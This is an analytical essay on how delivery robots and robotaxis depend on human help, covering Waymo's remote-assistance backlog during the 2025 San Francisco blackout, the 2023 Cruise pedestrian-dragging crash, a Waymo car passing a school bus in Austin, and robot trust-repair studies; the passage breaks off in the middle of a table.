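Passers-by often help delivery robots that get stuck. In *With a Little Help of Humans* (2022), Dobrosovestnova and colleagues found people in Tallinn, Estonia, freeing robots from snow without any arrangement with the company. For *Sharing the Sidewalk* (2023), Weinberg, Dwyer and colleagues observed robots during a city pilot in Pittsburgh and interviewed people on the street. They also saw people help robots that could not move, but they saw robots distract and obstruct others, including children and dogs, and heard about problems the robots might cause for disabled people. Many of the people they met knew little about the robots and made up their own explanations of what they were for.

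Rojas mentions another study, based on online videos, in which seven pedestrians pushed a stuck robot. After the robot started moving again, one of them walked along with their arms around it.

These studies show that strangers help stuck robots and some of the ways they do it, but not how often. People post videos of unusual or charming incidents rather than routine ones, and a count of seven helpers doesn't give a rate without a count of everyone who walked past. Novelty probably also makes people more likely to help, as it did with the office robots in Pittsburgh that asked people to press lift buttons. People may help less on a street where 30 robots pass each day than on one where the first robot has just appeared.

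The argument for relying on passers-by to help stuck robots is mostly about speed. A push takes ten seconds. Without it, the robot may block the pavement for 20 minutes until a field crew arrives. If everyone's time counts equally, the push saves the crew far more time than it takes from the passer-by, and it clears the pavement sooner. Helping is also voluntary, and many helpers seem to enjoy it. People similarly push strangers' cars out of the snow without feeling exploited.

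The objection is that passersby who help stuck robots are doing unpaid work for a business. A driver stuck in snow has had bad luck and might return the favour, but a delivery company chose to send its robots out in the snow and won't help passersby in return. It also keeps the money it saves on field crews, and the more reliably strangers help, the fewer crews it needs. Kim says that a robot service that gives shopkeepers new burdens or tasks could hardly be called a good one. There seems little reason to apply a lower standard to passersby, who are not even customers.

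Wheelchair users and parents with prams are among the people a stuck robot inconveniences most, and they are often the least able to move it. Anyone who tries may hurt their back or push the robot into the road just as it starts driving again. Event logs rarely record a push from a passer-by, so a company can wrongly credit the robot with recoveries that depended on strangers. If the company then expands to a street where nobody helps, it may need to intervene much more often.

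I think the objection is right about dependence and wrong about the help itself.

A company can let passers-by push a stuck robot free as long as its service would still work without their help. It therefore needs enough field crews to collect every stuck robot within a time agreed with the city. Helping is safer if the robot shows where to push and whom to call, and keeps its wheels still until the person has stepped back. The robot's motion sensors can usually detect that somebody has moved it, so the company can log the event as an intervention and count it against the autonomy share.

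## The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

Robotaxis are relevant here because, like other service robots, they call a remote operator when they are unsure. The San Francisco blackout is a well-documented case of one fleet making too many calls at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of the city. Traffic lights went dark, and cars run by Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, stopped at junctions to wait for an operator's answer. Some held up buses, fire crews and an ambulance.

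### How a Waymo car asks for help

Waymo describes its remote assistance in a letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026). When the driving software meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a question to a pool of operators, whom Waymo calls agents. An available agent with the right training reviews the question, sends an answer and returns to the pool. The question may be as simple as whether the cabin is clean, or it may require the agent to suggest a path round an obstacle. The car can reject the answer. In one of Waymo's examples, a car delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

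Waymo says its agents answer a car's question in "a matter of seconds" on average, and the cars resolve the vast majority of questions before an agent replies. A slow reply therefore does little harm on an ordinary day. Agents do not watch the cars between questions, and they cannot take over the driving. They do have a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 Waymo had used it only in training.

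According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents were on duty at any time that month for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Half of Waymo's agents work in Arizona and Michigan, and the other half in the Philippines. The median one-way delay on the connection is 150 milliseconds from the American centres and 250 from abroad.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* reports that all seven companies Markey questioned, including Tesla and Amazon's Zoox, refused to say how often their cars request remote help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret. The inquiry also found that Tesla's operators can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph, and that average one-way delays ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds because each company sets its own limit. Markey doubts the companies' assurance that their cars would reject dangerous advice, since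 a Waymo car in Austin illegally passed a school bus after an agent gave it wrong information. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that Markey asked the federal road-safety regulator to investigate and is drafting legislation.

Markey's report discusses delays of a fraction of a second at length. Those matter most in remote driving, where 300 milliseconds can be dangerous. In San Francisco, the problem was that cars had to wait for an available agent. Predicting that wait requires knowing how often cars request help, and that figure is missing.

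### The afternoon and evening of 20 December

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also requests an agent's confirmation that it can go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog.

Most of the times below come from two filings to the state regulator, one by Waymo (2026) and one by the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (2026) on behalf of the city's police, fire and emergency departments. The mayor's text message comes from Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

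| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | Some traffic lights are already dark |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation, find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise well above their usual level |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car on the way |
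| 5:28 pm | City staff first call Waymo's emergency hotline about the ambulance |
| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers call about a car that is fully blocking Grant Avenue, near a fire |
| 5:46 pm | The mayor texts Waymo's chief executive about a blocked fire engine |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service; city staff call again to ask when a crew will reach the ambulance |
| 6 to 8 pm | Reports of problem cars reach their peak |

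The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The city identified 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42 incidents, Waymo cars blocked public transport, delaying one transit vehicle by 41 minutes.

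The city thinks these figures are too low, because its staff were busy with the emergency and had little time to write reports. It also admits that it can't fully separate the harm done by the cars from that done by the power cut. Emergency calls were about 40% above the daily average that day, and the large majority were unrelated to driverless cars.

Waymo and the city disagree about when the trouble began. Waymo says its cars had no notable difficulty with dark signals in the first hours. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency department, told a hearing that problems started "almost immediately", according to The Voice of San Francisco. The car that blocked the street at the substation at 2:20 pm is evidence for Carroll's account, but a single blockage could have happened without any backlog of requests.

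### Vehicles or stoppages

The county transport authority, SFCTA, writes that "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis stalled", but only 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. The authority seems to have counted stoppages as cars. Waymo's filing gives 1,593 stoppages, an average of nearly two per car. The regulator defines a stoppage as a stop of at least two minutes in which a car cannot proceed without outside help.

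Waymo says the total of 1,593 may include cars that were not at dark signals but stuck in ordinary congestion or behind another stationary vehicle. It also says nobody can tell whether a car needed help without reviewing each case.

Over 96% of the stoppages ended when the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the rest, at most 64 cases. The transport authority counts at least 63 retrievals. In KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), a Waymo spokesperson put the total at 64 and said that Waymo's roadside crews or tow trucks handled 62 and police or firefighters handled two. But the city's records show that first responders moved cars in at least four incidents.

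The 96% figure is only partly reassuring because it leaves out how long each car was stopped. A car that drove on after three minutes counts the same as one that drove on after half an hour. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

### How the wait builds up

A fleet can run smoothly for months and then jam within an hour, as a short calculation shows. Suppose N cars share c free agents. An agent takes s minutes to answer each question, and a car drives for Z minutes between receiving an answer and sending its next question.

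When all the agents are busy, they give c/s answers a minute between them. Each car goes through a cycle in which it drives for Z minutes, waits for W minutes and then spends s minutes getting its answer. The fleet therefore sends N/(Z + W + s) questions a minute. In a lasting queue, the two rates are equal, which gives:

W = N·s/c − Z − s

If the result is zero or less, the agents can keep up and any queue soon clears.

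This example assumes 1,000 cars, half a minute per answer and 36 agents, about half of Waymo's 70, with the others busy in other cities. If each car asks a question every 30 minutes, the result is 13.9 − 30 − 0.5, well below zero. If each asks every three minutes, it is 13.9 − 3 − 0.5, or a wait of about ten minutes.

All of these inputs are assumptions, but Waymo's documents support a few better ones. There were at most 829 cars in the area, and fewer at any moment. The count of 70 agents dates from two months later, but it is a reasonable upper limit. The phrase "a matter of seconds" suggests that answers usually take less than half a minute, although answers about a dark junction full of pedestrians may take longer. Nothing Waymo has published gives Z.

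| Cars | Free agents | Time per answer | Time between questions | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36 | 30 seconds | 30 minutes | No lasting queue |
| 1,000 | 36 | 30 seconds | 3 minutes | 10.4 minutes |
| 829 | 36 | 30 seconds | 3 minutes | 8.0 minutes |
| 829 | 70 | 30 seconds | 3 minutes | 2.4 minutes |
| 829 | 36 | 10 seconds | 3 minutes | 40 seconds |

The range is too wide to reconstruct the evening, but the overall pattern doesn't depend on the exact inputs. With 829 cars, 36 agents and half a minute per answer, no lasting queue forms until the time between each car's questions falls below 11 minutes. Each further one-minute drop adds a minute to the wait. This fits Waymo's account of a fairly normal afternoon followed by a sudden backlog around 5 pm.

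The fan-out formula used for guide robots shows the same risk. At half a minute per answer, one agent can supervise 61 cars if each drives for 30 minutes between questions, but only seven if each drives for three. A fleet with 28 cars per agent, as in the first two rows, would have plenty of agents in the first case and far too few in the second.

The total workload was probably manageable. If each of the 7,000 crossings had required one half-minute answer, 36 agents could have handled them all in 97 minutes, about 15% of the time between noon and 11 pm. Some crossings may have required more than one answer, and cars also send requests for other reasons. Even so, the timing of the requests caused more problems than the total number.

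### Questions with a common cause

On an ordinary day, cars request help for unrelated reasons, such as a badly parked van or a door that a passenger left open. If a thousand cars each requested help every half hour, about 16 of the 36 agents would be busy at a time, and all 36 would almost never be busy at once by chance. A company can therefore plan its staffing from averages and have enough agents nearly every day.

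A blackout can cause hundreds of cars to request confirmation at once. Waymo normally relies on most cars resolving their requests without waiting for an agent, but in this blackout, cars that had requested confirmation at dark signals stayed where they were until someone answered.

Other kinds of help ran short for the same reason. The hotline for emergency services was jammed while the agents were overloaded, and retrieval crews had to get through the gridlock too. A passenger named Riva told Transport Topics about spending about three minutes trying to reach customer support from a stopped car.

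The stopped cars then made the problem worse. Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, points out in the comment *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others. A car stuck behind another may send a new question of its own, so questions arrive even more often. If an agent answers the car at the back first, that car still cannot move. Smith suggests that a company will have difficulty clearing such a jam if it treats each car as independent, and that poor handling of the queue can cause longer delays than the shortage of agents would by itself.

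At the March hearing, San Francisco supervisor Bilal Mahmood asked how Waymo could justify relying on agents in the Philippines during a local emergency. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, replied that the agents' location had made no difference. Jain was probably right about delay, because the distance adds only a tenth of a second each way to a wait of several minutes.

### Two readings of the failure

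Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not help so many cars at once, and said the company should have suspended the service as soon as its cars began having trouble.

Waymo presents the blackout as a new challenge that its cars mostly handled. It said the confirmation requests were a precaution from its early days that had worked in smaller outages, and that it was adapting them to the size of its fleet. At the hearing it apologised and took responsibility for the "communication gaps", but in January it had told the regulator that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the state's new rules to address.

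These accounts agree on the mechanism but differ on whether Waymo should have seen it coming. The evidence favours Koopman on this point. Waymo had kept a precaution designed for a small fleet while the fleet grew, and it knew how many agents it had. It also had a warning about the hotline on 8 June 2025, when city dispatchers called the line five times, for a total of 38 minutes. Waymo did not address the problem until the mayor sent a text.

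But the line between software and management is less clear than Koopman's phrase suggests, because Waymo had programmed the cars to wait for an answer, and that rule is only safe if an answer comes quickly. Smith asks whether a car that pauses in a traffic lane, in a way a human driver would not, should be classed as fully able to operate on its own. Aurora, a driverless-truck company that also replied to Markey, says it requires its trucks to stay safe if no operator responds, for example by pulling off the freeway. A car in a city has fewer places to go, but it should also have a better fallback than waiting in the road if nobody answers within a set time.

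### What would have helped

The cheapest remedy is to have cars request confirmation less often. Waymo now gets an alert when requests about dark signals surge, and can mark an area as blacked out so that cars there make fewer requests. In the example with 829 cars and 36 agents, raising the time between each car's requests from three minutes to 12 would eliminate the lasting queue. However, this removes human checks at junctions that are more dangerous than usual. Waymo's figure of 7,000 successful crossings doesn't show how much those checks help, because it combines crossings that an agent confirmed with those the cars made alone.

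Marking an area is also a fleet-wide instruction, so one person makes a decision once instead of 36 people making it hundreds of times. A mistake then affects every car, much like the deployment error behind the delivery-robot jam in Chicago. The instruction also has to reach the cars. Waymo designs its cars to find a place to pull over if they lose contact, but an earthquake could cut off the whole fleet at once, leaving hundreds of cars trying to pull over on damaged streets.

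Pulling over early reduces the number of cars that need help. Halving the fleet in the same example, from 829 to about 415, would cut the wait from eight minutes to just over two. Waymo suspended its service almost an hour after the surge began, and the city received most of its reports in the two hours after that. Some of those reports may have been about cars that had been stuck for a while, but cars can't clear a gridlocked street quickly after a company tells them to leave. Suspending the service also leaves passengers with one less way to get home. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the city's rail services were also reduced that evening, so people had fewer alternatives.

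Reserve staff would help, but a company would need a lot of them. To avoid a lasting queue when 829 cars each send a request every three minutes, Waymo would need about 118 free agents for San Francisco alone, compared with about 14 busy agents on a day when each car sends one every half hour. It could not hire them on the day of an outage, because agents have to pass a test for each type of request. Waymo says it has improved its staffing for major incidents, though its representative at the hearing could not say by how many people.

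Triage reorders the queue without shortening it, which helps because two minutes matter far more to an ambulance than to an empty taxi on a quiet street. Waymo told the hearing that it had created such a system. To use it well, the company must know where the emergencies are. On 20 December the city sent driverless-car companies two messages to avoid the area around the Grant Avenue fire, the first at 5:32 pm, but a Waymo car still blocked a fire crew. The city wants such messages to go straight into Waymo's software, but Waymo's representative would not commit to that.

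Companies should therefore first reduce the number of questions cars send to agents and cut traffic early, then triage the cars that still need help. Extra agents are worth having for questions that software can't safely skip, but no company is likely to pay for enough of them to cover a whole fleet on its worst evening.

### What has happened since

In January 2026, Waymo refused to tell the regulator how many cars had stalled or when, citing trade secrets (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). It published the totals three weeks later. The city still has no access to the time, place and length of each stoppage, which it wants for disaster planning.

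On 1 March a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin. Waymo had also kept a dispatcher on the line for 53 minutes before a California law took effect in July that requires companies to answer emergency hotlines within 30 seconds.

The next mass stoppage in San Francisco came on 4 July. The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* describes cars stuck near the Presidio, some of which ran out of power and had to be towed. Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, also reports that the cars blocked traffic. Congestion caused this stoppage, rather than dark traffic signals, and faster responses from agents would not have recharged the cars. Waymo could have sent fewer cars to the fireworks or kept more charge in reserve.

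In August the state approved Waymo's expansion into more of California. San Diego's transit agency had objected, citing the blackout as evidence that stopped cars could block its buses and trolleys. The California Public Utilities Commission ruled in its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) that this objection fell outside its review because another agency oversees road safety. Before approving the expansion, the commission asked Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions, and Waymo described its response teams and how it communicates with passengers.

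San Francisco had asked companies to go further by writing emergency plans that grow with their fleets and testing them with the city. The queue calculation supports this request. If the number of cars in the earlier example doubled from 829 to 1,658 and the number of agents stayed the same, the wait would rise from eight minutes to almost 20. Waymo expects its cars to send agents fewer questions per mile as they improve, which will help on ordinary days, but in a crisis only if the cars have learned to handle that particular crisis.

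A storm on 18 November 2026 tested whether acting early would limit disruption. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* says that Waymo tracked the storm, reduced its fleet in advance and paused the service at about 11 am. Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that several cars still got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams. The known disruption was much smaller than in the blackout, which is encouraging, but storms can be forecast. With a substation fire, which comes without such notice, the company has to react to the first signs of trouble.

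Two days later Waymo issued two recalls covering its entire fleet, by then 4,488 cars. One concerns closed freeway lanes. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that California had banned the cars from its freeways after they repeatedly entered construction zones, and that Waymo's only fix so far is to keep them off freeways.

The other recall is relevant to blackouts because police often direct traffic by hand during them, as they did in San Francisco. A Waymo car would stop at an officer's signal but might then enter the junction without permission. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that such junctions are hard for a robotaxi because the car may lose sight of the officer, or the person waving it through a red light may not be an officer. The fault affects software from before an update on 17 September 2026, according to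 界面's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026). Until that update, a car that Waymo had told to cross dark junctions with fewer confirmations might also have driven off while an officer was still signalling it to wait.

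## Wrong recovery and wrong advice: robotaxis in San Francisco in 2023 and Austin in 2026

In the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's cars blocked streets while they waited for an operator. Two years earlier in the same city, on 2 October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), hit a pedestrian and stopped. It then pulled over without waiting for an operator, while she was trapped underneath. In Austin in January 2026, a Waymo car stopped at a school bus that was picking up children and requested help from an operator. The operator gave the wrong answer, and the car drove past the bus.

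### Nine seconds in San Francisco

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how Cruise had dealt with regulators after the crash, and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission. Smith (2024) cautions that Quinn Emanuel's clients included GM, and that the firm's report describes Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of GM's. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, recommends treating both reports as the most favourable account Cruise could give.

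At about 9:29 pm, the pedestrian was crossing 5th Street against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She had crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the next one, where a Nissan hit her and threw her back into the Cruise car's path. The Nissan's driver fled, and the Cruise car had nobody inside.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph |
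| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car starts to brake, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It moves off again |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car |
| 5.8 | A wheel-speed mismatch triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

Exponent concluded that a human driver probably could not have avoided hitting her, although the car would have missed her if it had commanded braking the moment she landed in its lane. Koopman also faults the car for speeding up from 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing that lane. The second movement is easier to judge, since Exponent wrote that an alert human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

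### Why the car moved again

Cruise's software made an emergency stop after a severe collision, but after a milder one it pulled over in the outermost lane to get clear of traffic. The choice depended partly on the side of impact, which the software estimated from the tracked positions of nearby objects just before contact.

The pedestrian was so close to the front bumper that the laser scanners could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore located her beside the car, classed the crash as a side impact and started to pull the car over.

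The car was already in the outermost lane, so even this response should have left it where it was. But the software's map had the edge of the lane in the wrong place, so it rejected the car's position as a stopping place and drove on.

Better recognition of pedestrians would not have prevented this, because when responding to a collision, Cruise's software treated anything that was not a vehicle or other large object as a person. The car therefore moved off assuming it had hit somebody, but it had misjudged where that person was.

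A camera on the car's left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected them but did not identify or track them. It stopped the car only because her body was holding back a wheel, and it classed that resistance as a fault in the car. By then the car had dragged her about 20 feet (six metres), at up to 7.7 mph. It might otherwise have gone on for 100 feet.

### What the remote staff knew

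Cruise's remote assistance contractors, who worked in Arizona, connected to the car's video and audio within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already moving. One later told a Cruise interviewer, "You could see and hear the bumps," and another had seen the car pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not interview either of them. The day after the impact, Cruise told the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, that remote staff could detect that the pedestrian was trapped.

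The operators had no real chance to prevent the dragging. The car paused for only a twentieth of a second before it moved again. An operator who connected at five seconds would have had less than four seconds before the car finally stopped, and the video was slightly delayed.

The car had started to move before the remote assistance operators connected, which also contradicts an explanation that Cruise staff prepared for NHTSA. In that explanation, the car pulled over because remote assistance had characterised the crash as a minor collision.

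The operators' knowledge did not reach the people managing the crisis. Cruise's incident team at first rated the crash as minor and took two hours to upgrade it. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood that showed how far the car had moved, but the pictures did not reach Cruise's database until 2:23 am. At 3:45 am a manager worked out from the remote assistance data that the car had moved with the pedestrian underneath. A bystander called the emergency services, and Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors had done so.

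### What Cruise told regulators

By the morning of 3 October, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. In a meeting to prepare for NHTSA, a company lawyer called it the "Biggest issue candidly". Cruise's staff still planned to play a 45-second video and answer whatever the regulators asked. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging at the NHTSA meeting, where the presenter's internet connection kept failing. According to at least two people there, the presenter also paused the video after the impact to take questions and never restarted it.

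NHTSA received the full video that afternoon, but Cruise omitted the dragging from its first two written reports to the agency. San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials saw the full video and, according to Cruise employees, discussed the dragging with them. Cruise kept telling journalists that the car had stopped immediately after the impact, even hours after its communications staff knew it had not.

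California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) maintained that the video it saw had ended at the first stop. Quinn Emanuel thought Cruise had probably played the full version, or tried to, and did not find that anyone had set out to mislead regulators. It also recorded second-hand accounts that an employee was relieved the DMV had not noticed the dragging. Three people recalled that someone may have mentioned a "minimal risk condition" at that meeting. Officials could have learned from that term that the car had tried to reach a safe stop, but not that a person was under it.

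The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, citing the car's behaviour and Cruise's failure to disclose it. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the chief executive resigned, and that Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its employees. The US Department of Justice and the Securities and Exchange Commission were among the agencies investigating. In January 2024 Cruise offered a settlement to the state utilities commission, which was considering sanctions against Cruise for providing incomplete information.

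### When pulling over is the wrong recovery

Pulling over is a sensible response to most faults. A car with a broken sensor is safer at the kerb than in a traffic lane, both for itself and for the drivers behind it. But if the car has lost track of a person close by, any movement could run them over. Koopman argues that after a collision a vehicle should not move until it has located every pedestrian and cyclist, including any under the car.

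Cruise had been heavily criticized for stranded robotaxis, and Koopman suggests that this may have influenced its decision to design cars that get out of the way quickly. Waiting for an operator after a collision with a person would have caused little delay overall, though, because such collisions are much rarer than questions about traffic lights. Cruise counted the San Francisco collision as its first pedestrian injury in over five million miles. If no operator answers, a car that may have hit someone should stay put, even though a car that is only unsure about a dark traffic signal needs a way to clear the road.

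A Waymo crash near an elementary school in Santa Monica followed this slower sequence. According to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision*, the car hit a student who had hurried out between queued vehicles, and it stopped in its lane almost immediately. The student walked to the kerb. A remote operator called 911 and only later directed the car to the side of the road.

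The rule also applies to slower robots. The STRANDS office robots stayed still after a bump until somebody pushed them clear. This took up people's time, but a robot that reverses after a collision may run into someone who has fallen behind it. Running the motors faster, as the STRANDS robots did on carpet, would hurt somebody whose foot was caught by a wheel.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

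The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, describes the Austin event in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, in clear daylight, an empty Waymo car approached a school bus from the opposite direction. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out, so Texas law required approaching drivers to stop. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop.

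Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent its remote operators the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth vehicle had passed, an operator in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and a vehicle behind it did the same. Six vehicles passed the bus in total, only one of them Waymo's, and there was no crash.

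The NTSB gives the operator's location but does not describe what the operator could see or explain the wrong answer. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asks whether the operator held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection delivered outdated information. Neither a missing licence nor a slow connection seems a likely cause. Only Waymo operators who work abroad need no US licence, and this one was in Michigan. The usual connection delay is also too short to matter, since the bus still had its stop arms out after the operator answered.

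The images may have been the problem. A still image can catch a flashing light between flashes, and passing traffic can hide a stop arm or make the bus seem inactive. The full investigation may settle this. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected it to take 12 to 24 months.

Waymo's cars had also passed school buses because of their own software. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped or slowed for a school bus and then moved off too early. Waymo had programmed the cars not to hold up buses. After a software release in August 2025 changed how they predicted other vehicles' behaviour, some wrongly calculated that they were blocking the bus and drove on to get out of its way. Waymo recalled 3,067 cars and had updated them all by 17 November 2025.

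The updates did not end the problem. The NTSB is investigating another case of a Waymo vehicle passing a school bus, in Austin on 25 March 2026, according to Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA is reviewing whether the fix was adequate, and that most of the incidents happened after November 2025.

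Cruise and Waymo had both programmed their cars to get out of other people's way, and in both cities that rule made a car move when it should have stayed still.

### Why the car accepted the answer

Waymo and the other companies have assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox, for example, wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk".

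Such a safeguard can work when an operator suggests a path, because the software can compare the path with what the sensors detect. It is much weaker when the operator answers a question of fact, such as whether a bus's signals are active. The software requests help because it cannot reliably determine the answer itself, so it has little to check the operator's answer against. The car can still brake for a child it detects, and Waymo stresses in its recall report that this ability kept working, but a child may run out from behind the bus too late for any car to stop.

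In San Francisco, the software acted before a person could judge the scene, while in Austin a person overrode the software's cautious response. More human control would have helped in the first case but did harm in the second, so the amount of human control is a poor guide to safety. A better test is whether a single mistake, by software or by a person, can make a stopped robot move near people.

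Remote driving fails this test most easily. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reports that Tesla has filed a crash report with NHTSA formally classified as a remote operator collision.

### Which decisions need a second check

A second check is worthwhile when an answer would set the robot moving, someone could be hidden nearby, and the robot's sensors cannot confirm the answer. Driving past a school bus and moving after a collision both meet these conditions, but checking whether a taxi's cabin is clean does not.

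Only decisions to move need the check. One operator should be able to keep a car stopped, but releasing it should take two operators, or one operator and clear evidence from the car's sensors. At a school bus, a mistaken "No" could kill a child, whereas the usual result of a mistaken "Yes" is a short wait. A bus that has broken down with its stop arms out could hold a car for much longer, which makes it worth using a second operator.

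A second operator helps less if both operators look at the same poor image. Suppose each operator wrongly releases a car in 1 of 100 cases. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 1 of 10,000 cases. But if half of the errors come from images that would mislead anyone, both will be wrong in about 1 of 200 cases, so the second operator only halves the risk. The second operator should therefore have different evidence, such as another camera's view or a later image.

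These checks also take up operators' time, and there were too few operators during the blackout. A company would have to limit the checks to a few kinds of question and keep the car stopped if no second operator is free.

### What the operator needs to see

Waymo's question in Austin covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on, so the answer "No" could apply to either. Asking the two questions separately would show where the operator and the software disagreed. The operator should also be able to answer "I can't tell", which would keep the car stopped.

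For a school bus, the operator needs several seconds of video, a close view of the lights and stop arms, and the age of the images. The screen should also state what the car will do after each answer, because an operator who knows that "No" will send the car past the bus has a reason to look again.

After a collision, the operator needs continuous footage from before the impact to the present, including the view from every camera that covers the ground beside the car. Cruise's car first sent a three-second clip of the impact and then, three minutes after the crash, a 14-second clip that left out the dragging. The nine-camera video that showed the dragging was ready at 2:14 am, but Cruise's system did not notify anyone until 6:28 am.

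If the operator cannot find the person in the images, the car should stay still until someone at the scene has looked underneath. In San Francisco, emergency crews arrived eight minutes after the impact and told the remote staff to keep the car where it was.

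## Experiments on what a robot should do and say after it fails

People beside a stopped robot can judge the situation only by its words and movements, while an operator can study camera images before deciding what it should do next. To find out which robot responses work best, researchers make robots fail on purpose and compare people's reactions. Much of this work concerns trust repair, which is anything a robot does to regain trust after a mistake.

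### A warning, an apology or a free drink

In *Gracefully Mitigating Breakdowns in Robotic Services*, Lee, Kiesler and colleagues (2010) showed 317 people online a video of one of two robots, followed by a short story. In the story, Chris, who has a knee injury, asks the robot for a Coke and it brings a Sprite. Depending on the version, the robot then says "OK", apologises, lets Chris have the drink for free, or offers to try again or look at a picture of a Coke. In half of these versions, it had warned Chris beforehand that Coke might be hard to identify. Two more groups read a story with no mistake. Participants rated the robot, and guessed how Chris would feel, on five-point scales.

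| Robot's response | Satisfaction | Would use it again | Politeness | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mistake | 4.64 | 4.61 | 3.81 | 3.81 |
| "OK" | 2.16 | 2.66 | 3.24 | 2.84 |
| Apology | 2.46 | 3.06* | 3.97* | 3.01 |
| Free drink | 2.68* | 2.99 | 3.62* | 2.85 |
| Options | 2.36 | 3.12* | 3.69* | 2.79 |

*Significantly better than "OK".

The free drink restored about a fifth of the lost satisfaction, and the options restored about a quarter of the lost willingness to use the robot again. No response significantly raised trust. An apology made the robot seem at least as polite as one that had brought the right drink, but this did not make up for bringing the wrong one.

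The advance warning raised trust from 2.73 to 3.01 and made the robot seem more competent. It had no significant effect on satisfaction or on willingness to use the robot again. Lee and colleagues tested the warning only in stories where the robot then failed, so they could not measure any drawbacks when the robot succeeds. A robot that warned before every order and got nine in ten right would give nine needless warnings for each useful one, which is a reason to reserve warnings for tasks the robot often gets wrong.

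The best response also depended on what people expected from a service. Before the story, participants answered questions about restaurants. Those who valued a good relationship with the waiter responded best to the apology, and liked the free drink little more than no response. Those who cared most about efficiency preferred the free drink and tended to dislike the options, perhaps because these meant more work for Chris. Lee and colleagues suggest that a robot could guess which of these a person values more from whether they say hello.

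These results apply to customers. A pedestrian blocked by a robot has no order to refund and mainly needs the robot to move.

### When the robot keeps making mistakes

A robot that works all day may fail several times in front of the same person. Esterwood and Robert (2022), in *Having the Right Attitude*, asked 100 people online to check ten boxes that a robot picked out in a virtual warehouse. The third, sixth and ninth boxes were wrong. The robot stayed silent with one group of 20 and gave each of the other four groups one of these responses after every mistake. The last column comes from Esterwood's *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023).

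| Response | What the robot said | How it is supposed to work |
|---|---|---|
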